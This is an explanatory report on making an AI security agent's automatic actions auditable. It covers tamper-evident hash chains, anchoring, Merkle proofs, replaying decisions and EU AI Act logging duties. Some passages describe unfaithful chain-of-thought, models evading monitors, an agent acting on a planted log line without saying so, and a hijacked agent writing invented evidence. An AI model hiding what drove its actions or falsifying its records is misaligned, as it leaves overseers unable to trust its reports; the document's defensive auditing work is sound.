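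In Bromiley's survey, 7% of organisations using AI for security called their deployment fully autonomous. In July, SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reported the general release of an agent that contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself when its confidence is high. Disabling the wrong account can stop someone from working or lock out an administrator, so it is hard to call this kind of containment low-risk.

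A literal reading of the guidance would rule out almost any agent in a SOC, because investigating an attack means reading sensitive logs. The agencies were writing about agents in general and did not weigh the harm of leaving an attacker connected. They do recommend widening an agent's autonomy in stages. Letting an agent isolate ordinary laptops seems consistent with their emphasis on reversibility if there is a cap on how many it can isolate and each action is easy to undo, but letting it disable administrator accounts without approval does not.

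The agencies also advise organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive work, which could settle much of the disagreement. An agent could investigate with read-only access, while a playbook isolates laptops under fixed conditions and a person decides cases the playbook's writers did not foresee.

Whichever arrangement a company chooses, it needs to be able to stop the system quickly. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors and risk managers, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. Without a cap on isolations, an agent that wrongly isolated one machine every ten seconds would disconnect 360 in an hour.

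## What record makes an automatic action auditable?

An audit trail is a protected record that lets an outsider establish what the software did, on what evidence, under which version of the rules and with whose permission, and whether the SOC could undo it. A policy verifier does not provide this record by itself. The SOCpilot researchers had to infer approvals because they had no logs of them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in earlier work that replayed agents' past actions to look for violations, where missing approvals and timestamps limited what the software could check.

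### A record of one isolation

Suppose the agent in the payroll case proposes isolating the payroll server, and the head of finance agrees. The record might look like this:

| Auditor's question | What the record contains |
| --- | --- |
| What evidence did the agent have? | An EDR alert from 14:02 about a password-copying tool, 33 lines from the server's login log, and the maintenance schedule, which lists no work. For each item, its source, the time of collection, a copy of the text and whether an attacker could have written it |
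| Which AI system made the proposal? | The model version, prompt version 14, tool versions and settings |
| What did it propose? | Isolating the payroll server, with 92% stated confidence and written reasons |
| Which rules applied? | Policy version 8, under which isolating a server needs permission. Result: action held |
| Who gave permission? | The head of finance, at 14:06, for this server only, with a copy of the request as it appeared on screen |
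| What happened? | The software sent the command at 14:06, and the EDR software confirmed the isolation at 14:07 |
| Could the SOC undo it? | Yes. An analyst reconnected the server at 16:20, and the salary payments ran two hours late |

The log needs separate entries for the proposal, the permission, the command and the confirmation because each can happen without the next. If the EDR software never confirms the isolation, the server may still be online even though the log contains an approved command. The software should write each entry as the event happens, since a crash halfway through could otherwise leave an isolated server and no record of why. The log should also include proposals that the verifier blocked or a person refused, because without them nobody can count how often the agent tries to break a rule.

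An auditor can fairly easily check whether the isolation was within policy by comparing the proposal and the permission in the record with policy version 8. To check whether the isolation was correct, the auditor needs the evidence and whatever investigators later found on the server. To check whether the agent is consistent, the auditor needs many records of similar alerts that the same model and prompt version handled.

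Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow, and retesting whatever the change affects. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype log in which each entry has a timestamp and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An auditor can filter the log to list every event that involved one model between two dates. If the payroll company found a mistake in prompt version 14, it could use the same kind of filter to find every isolation the agent had proposed under that version.

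In a long investigation, a log of the agent's commands may not be enough. Agents often condense their earlier notes to make room for new ones, and an instruction can be lost in the process. Suppose an analyst tells the agent at the start not to touch the backup server, and an hour later the agent's summary omits this. The log would show the agent isolating the backup server but not where it lost the instruction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore proposes writing an audit record whenever information moves from one form to another, for example when the agent condenses its notes, updates its long-term memory or returns to an earlier state.

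The records also have to be easy to search. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 records from AI agents that develop financial strategies. A language model acted as the auditor and could look up the same number of items in each of three versions of the records.

| What the auditor could see | Requested evidence found | Decisions reconstructed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files organised by stage, with links between them | 100% | 44 of 44 |
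| The same files without that organisation | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The difference is probably smaller than the zeros indicate, because a decision counted as reconstructed only if it met several conditions. A person with unlimited time might also have found more in the unorganised files. But a SOC that keeps its alerts, prompts and approvals in three unconnected systems is in much the same position as the auditor in the middle row.

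### How a log can reveal tampering

An intruder who gains control of a network, or an employee who approved a damaging mistake, may want to change the log. Audit systems usually can't prevent this, but they can make it evident by using fingerprints, or hashes, which are short values that software calculates from data. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit fingerprint however long the data is. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one letter gives a very different one.

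In a hash chain, each entry also contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. The table shows three entries with invented, shortened fingerprints.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41 | Agent proposes isolating the payroll server | 5d20 | 7c1e |
| 42 | Head of finance refuses permission | 7c1e | 9b04 |
| 43 | Software cancels the action | 9b04 | c3f8 |

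If someone later changes "refuses" to "grants" in entry 42, its fingerprint changes to, say, e2d7, which no longer matches the 9b04 stored in entry 43. Deleting entry 42 or swapping it with another also breaks the chain. *AuditWeave* (2026), which keeps audit records of AI-assisted work, recalculates every fingerprint and reports which entry fails. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which tools an agent may use, also numbers its entries and reports whether the break is a missing number, a wrong link or altered content.

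Anyone who can rewrite one entry in the chain can usually rewrite all the later ones too. After changing entry 42, an intruder can calculate its new fingerprint, put that into entry 43, and continue to the end of the log. Even with a million entries, this could take only seconds, and the new chain would pass every check. A checking program that has only the log file can therefore detect tampering only if the intruder leaves some of the old fingerprints in place, although *AuditWeave* describes the file and the program as enough. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which applies the same method to robots controlled by language models, warns that an attacker could delete the whole log or replace it with a new chain.

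The remedy, called anchoring, is to copy the newest fingerprint to a place that neither the agent nor an intruder on the company's network can change. That fingerprint depends on every earlier entry, so a rewritten chain will end in a different fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* suggests cloud storage that blocks changes for a set period, or a public log that allows only additions.

An intruder can change any entry written since the last anchor without being detected. If the SOC anchors its log every hour on the hour, an intruder who gets in at 10:59 could rewrite 59 minutes of entries. *AuthGuard-R* therefore recommends anchoring after every privileged action in high-risk settings. The system in the earlier example proposed 119 containment actions a day, so this would add at most 119 anchors a day. The SOC also has to decide whether an action should wait for its anchor. If it does, an attacker who blocks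 the anchoring service also blocks containment, so it is probably better to isolate the laptop first and anchor the record a moment later.

The right place for the anchor depends on whom the auditor distrusts. Storing it under a separate password may be enough to expose an outside intruder, but it would not convince a supplier who suspects the company of changing its own records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the company if it runs both the log and its protection. Its system publishes fingerprints on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) does the same for agents that carry out long tasks. Only the fingerprints need to leave the company, so the records can stay private. For most disputes, an independent timestamping service would serve the same purpose, as long as both sides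 trust it.

### Proving that one entry is present

To check entry 42 in a hash chain of a million entries, an auditor has to recalculate every link after it, up to the newest fingerprint. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. Software fingerprints each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats until one fingerprint, the root, is left. Eight entries produce four pairs, then two, then the root.

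To prove that entry 3 is among the eight, the SOC gives the auditor that entry and three fingerprints, which cover entry 4, entries 1 and 2 together, and entries 5 to 8 together. The auditor combines entry 3 with each of these in turn and checks that the result matches the anchored root. Doubling the length of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) needs 20 fingerprints, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

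The auditor doesn't see any other entry, so the payroll company could prove to a supplier that it recorded isolating a shared server on a certain day without showing the supplier the rest of its security log.

### What an intact log cannot show

An intact chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the last anchor, but it doesn't show that they were true or that they cover everything that happened. If an analyst disables an account by hand in the company directory, the agent's log may have neither an entry for it nor a gap in the numbering, because the software never assigned the action a number.

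Comparing the agent's log with records from other systems can reveal missing events. If the EDR software lists 212 isolations for the month and the agent's log lists 209, three need explaining. The comparison is useful only if an intruder could not have edited both lists.

False entries are harder to detect. If an attacker takes over the head of finance's account and approves the isolation of the payroll server, the log will contain a genuine account name, a valid approval and an unbroken chain, but it will be wrong about who gave permission. A hijacked agent can also enter invented evidence under its own valid identity. *aiAuthZ* reduces this risk by running its permission checks on a different machine, so the agent holds neither the keys nor the policy and cannot write its own approvals, although it still supplies the requests, which can be false.

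The damage is smaller if a separate program collects the evidence. In the payroll case, that program could copy the login records directly from the server, so the auditor would not have to rely on the agent's account of them. But if the attacker had already changed the server's logs, the copy would contain the same changes.

### Replaying a decision

An auditor may want to run a past decision again. There are several ways to do this, and they answer different questions.

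| What the auditor reruns | What stays the same | What it can establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rules, on the recorded proposal | The model's output, the facts and the policy version | Whether the verifier applied the policy correctly |
| The model, on the saved evidence | The prompt and what the tools returned | How much the model's answer varies on this case |
| The model, with live tools | The original alert and prompt | What the agent would do today |

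An auditor can rerun the rules exactly by using the model's recorded output instead of calling the model again. In *Reliable Before Profitable*, the auditor reconstructed all 44 decisions this way from the organised records. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) applies the idea to whole runs. Its software fingerprints each request to a model or tool and saves the response. During a replay, it looks up the fingerprint and returns the saved response instead of making a new call.

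Even ordinary rules can give a different result on replay if they depend on something that nobody saved. Suppose a rule forbids isolating the payroll server on payday and gets the date from the computer's clock. If an auditor replays a payday decision a week later, the rule will allow the action it originally blocked. *The Log is the Agent* describes a strict mode that catches this kind of mistake and identifies the event responsible. The solution is to save the date with the proposal and have the rule read it from there. The same applies to the list of protected servers and the record of who had authority to approve.

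Exact replay also lets a SOC test a draft policy on old cases, for example by counting how many of last year's proposed isolations the draft would have blocked. Each result is reliable only until the draft's decision first differs from the recorded one. If the draft had blocked an isolation, the attacker might have gone further and the agent would have seen different evidence, so the rest of the recorded incident no longer applies.

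Asking the model again is less reliable because its answer can vary even at temperature zero. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) separates two sources of variation. If the auditor gives the agent the saved tool responses, any difference in its answer comes from the model or the software that runs it. If the agent searches live data instead, changes in the data may also affect the answer. In the payroll case, a live search a month later might find that the administrator's account no longer exists.

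Two runs can also reach the same decision by different steps. This is harmless if they only looked up the account and the workstation in a different order, but it matters if one run never checked the maintenance schedule. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore separately compares the decision, the set of tools used and the order in which they were used.

If the auditor reruns the payroll alert 20 times on the saved evidence and the agent proposes isolating the server in 14 of them, the original decision was probably far from certain. That is useful to know before letting the agent act alone, but it does not show why the agent proposed isolation the first time. The auditor may also be unable to run the test if the company rents the model and the provider has withdrawn that version.

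### Why a model's stated reasons are not proof

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an agent's log can include this text. Pan and colleagues warn that the written reasoning can be unfaithful to the process that produced the conclusion, even when the conclusion is correct. The model generates its reasons the same way as any other text, and nothing ensures that they include everything that influenced the choice. An auditor can easily mistake them for a record of what caused the action.

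In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. An agent could similarly act on a line that an attacker planted in a log, while giving only plausible reasons that don't mention it.

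Written reasoning seems to be more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that models had difficulty hiding their intentions on tasks too hard to solve without writing out the steps. Tracing an intruder across several machines may be such a task, but deciding whether to close a routine alert probably isn't.

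The reasoning is still worth keeping because the auditor can use it to decide what to check. If the agent wrote that the maintenance schedule listed no work, the auditor can check the saved schedule. If the agent wrote that it was ignoring a rule, the SOC has a serious problem whatever caused the action. The log should also record whether the saved reasoning is complete or a summary, since some providers supply only a summary.

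An experiment is better evidence of cause. Suppose an auditor suspects that a planted log line led the agent to dismiss an alert. The auditor can rerun the case 20 times with the line and 20 times without it. If the agent dismisses the alert 18 times with the line and 3 times without, the line clearly influences the agent's decision. Anthropic used a similar method when it reran parts of one of its incidents with added clues. Such a test shows what usually affects the decision, though it cannot prove what happened in a single run.

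### Storage, privacy and secrets

Fingerprints take little storage or computing time. If a SOC handles 10,000 alerts a day and writes ten log entries for each, a 32-byte fingerprint in every entry adds 3.2 megabytes a day. An ordinary processor can fingerprint 200 kilobytes of text in about a millisecond, while a model takes seconds to answer.

The evidence takes up far more space. If the agent reads 200 kilobytes of text per alert, one copy of everything takes up 2 gigabytes a day, or about 730 gigabytes a year. Logging every request in full would take up much more, because agents usually send the model their whole history with each new request. If the text grows evenly over 20 requests, the log would store about 21 gigabytes a day. Saving each piece of text once and referring to it by its fingerprint avoids the repetition.

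Checks that use another model could cost more than storage. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a model has to judge whether an agent's condensed notes still contain an earlier instruction. The cost of that check is unknown, as is the share of real failures it would catch.

The log is also sensitive. In the payroll case, it could contain the clerk's emails, employees' names and salaries, and a command with the administrator's password. *Chronicle* (2026), a replay tool for testing agents, warns that its recordings copy prompts and tool inputs and may include secrets or personal data. An attacker who can read the log also learns which evidence the SOC has found and which rules limit its software. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* leaves confidentiality out of scope, so anyone who adopts that design has to add encryption and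 access controls.

Software can remove known passwords before it writes an entry, but removing text may make a later replay inexact. A company may also have to delete personal data while keeping the chain intact. *aiAuthZ* handles this by encrypting the sensitive content and calculating each entry's fingerprint from a fingerprint of that content, not from the encrypted copy. After the retention period, it erases the encrypted copy and records the erasure as a new entry. The rest of the original entry remains, and the chain can still be verified.

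After the erasure, the auditor can confirm that the head of finance approved the isolation but can no longer judge whether the evidence justified it. The remaining fingerprint may also reveal the original content if it was short. Someone who suspects that the content was a six-digit employee number can fingerprint all one million possibilities and look for a match. To prevent this, the system can add a secret random value to the content before calculating the fingerprint, then delete that value when it deletes the content.

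### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article specifies what the records must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, and it does not mention hash chains or any other protection against tampering.

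Article 19 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to retain the logs they control. According to the Future of Life Institute text, they must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, and FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) gives the same six-month minimum for them. A company that builds its own agent could be both.

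None of these duties applies yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as certain ones in employment and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
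| Systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), an Annex III system already in use before December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply. Technical standards are also late. Only one of the official standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

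Most SOC tools will probably fall outside these duties. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply. Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the Act that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this exclusion to, for example, a system that monitors an electricity grid's networks for intrusions and a decoy system that neutralises threats in real time. A security tool is therefore not high-risk simply because it takes action. The draft also limits the infrastructure class to organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical. FireTail's claim that Article 12 applies to most enterprises using AI in their operations is therefore much too broad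 for SOCs.

The word "solely" could still affect which systems are exempt. The grid monitor in the Commission's example only alerts staff and works independently of the systems that control the physical grid. An agent that can disconnect a computer controlling water pressure is harder to classify. It appears to be exempt under the draft if its only purpose is to stop intruders. But if the operator also relies on it to shut down equipment before a pipe bursts, it has a direct safety role and the exemption no longer applies.

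Recital 55 also gives no general exemption for security software inside regulated products. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit the exclusion to critical infrastructure. Under the draft, a product's cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people's health or property, and false positives count as failures. For example, AI security software in a hospital infusion pump might mistake a dosage update for an attack and block it. That software could be high-risk if the pump also needs an outside safety assessment before sale. Software whose failure could only delay payroll would not be a safety component, because the draft excludes purely financial loss.

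This part of the law is not settled. The European Commission issued its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* as a draft, with a consultation ending on 23 July 2026. The draft quotes the definition of "safety component" that applied before the Digital Omnibus. Legislators changed that definition because the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Other categories in Annex III need a separate check. For instance, a company that used its security logs to evaluate employees' performance could not rely on Recital 55.

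A SOC outside the high-risk class still has to decide how long to keep its records, and six months may be too short, because espionage intrusions often go unnoticed for months. If a company kept its logs for only six months and discovered an intrusion eight months after it began, it could not check whether its agent had dismissed the first alert.
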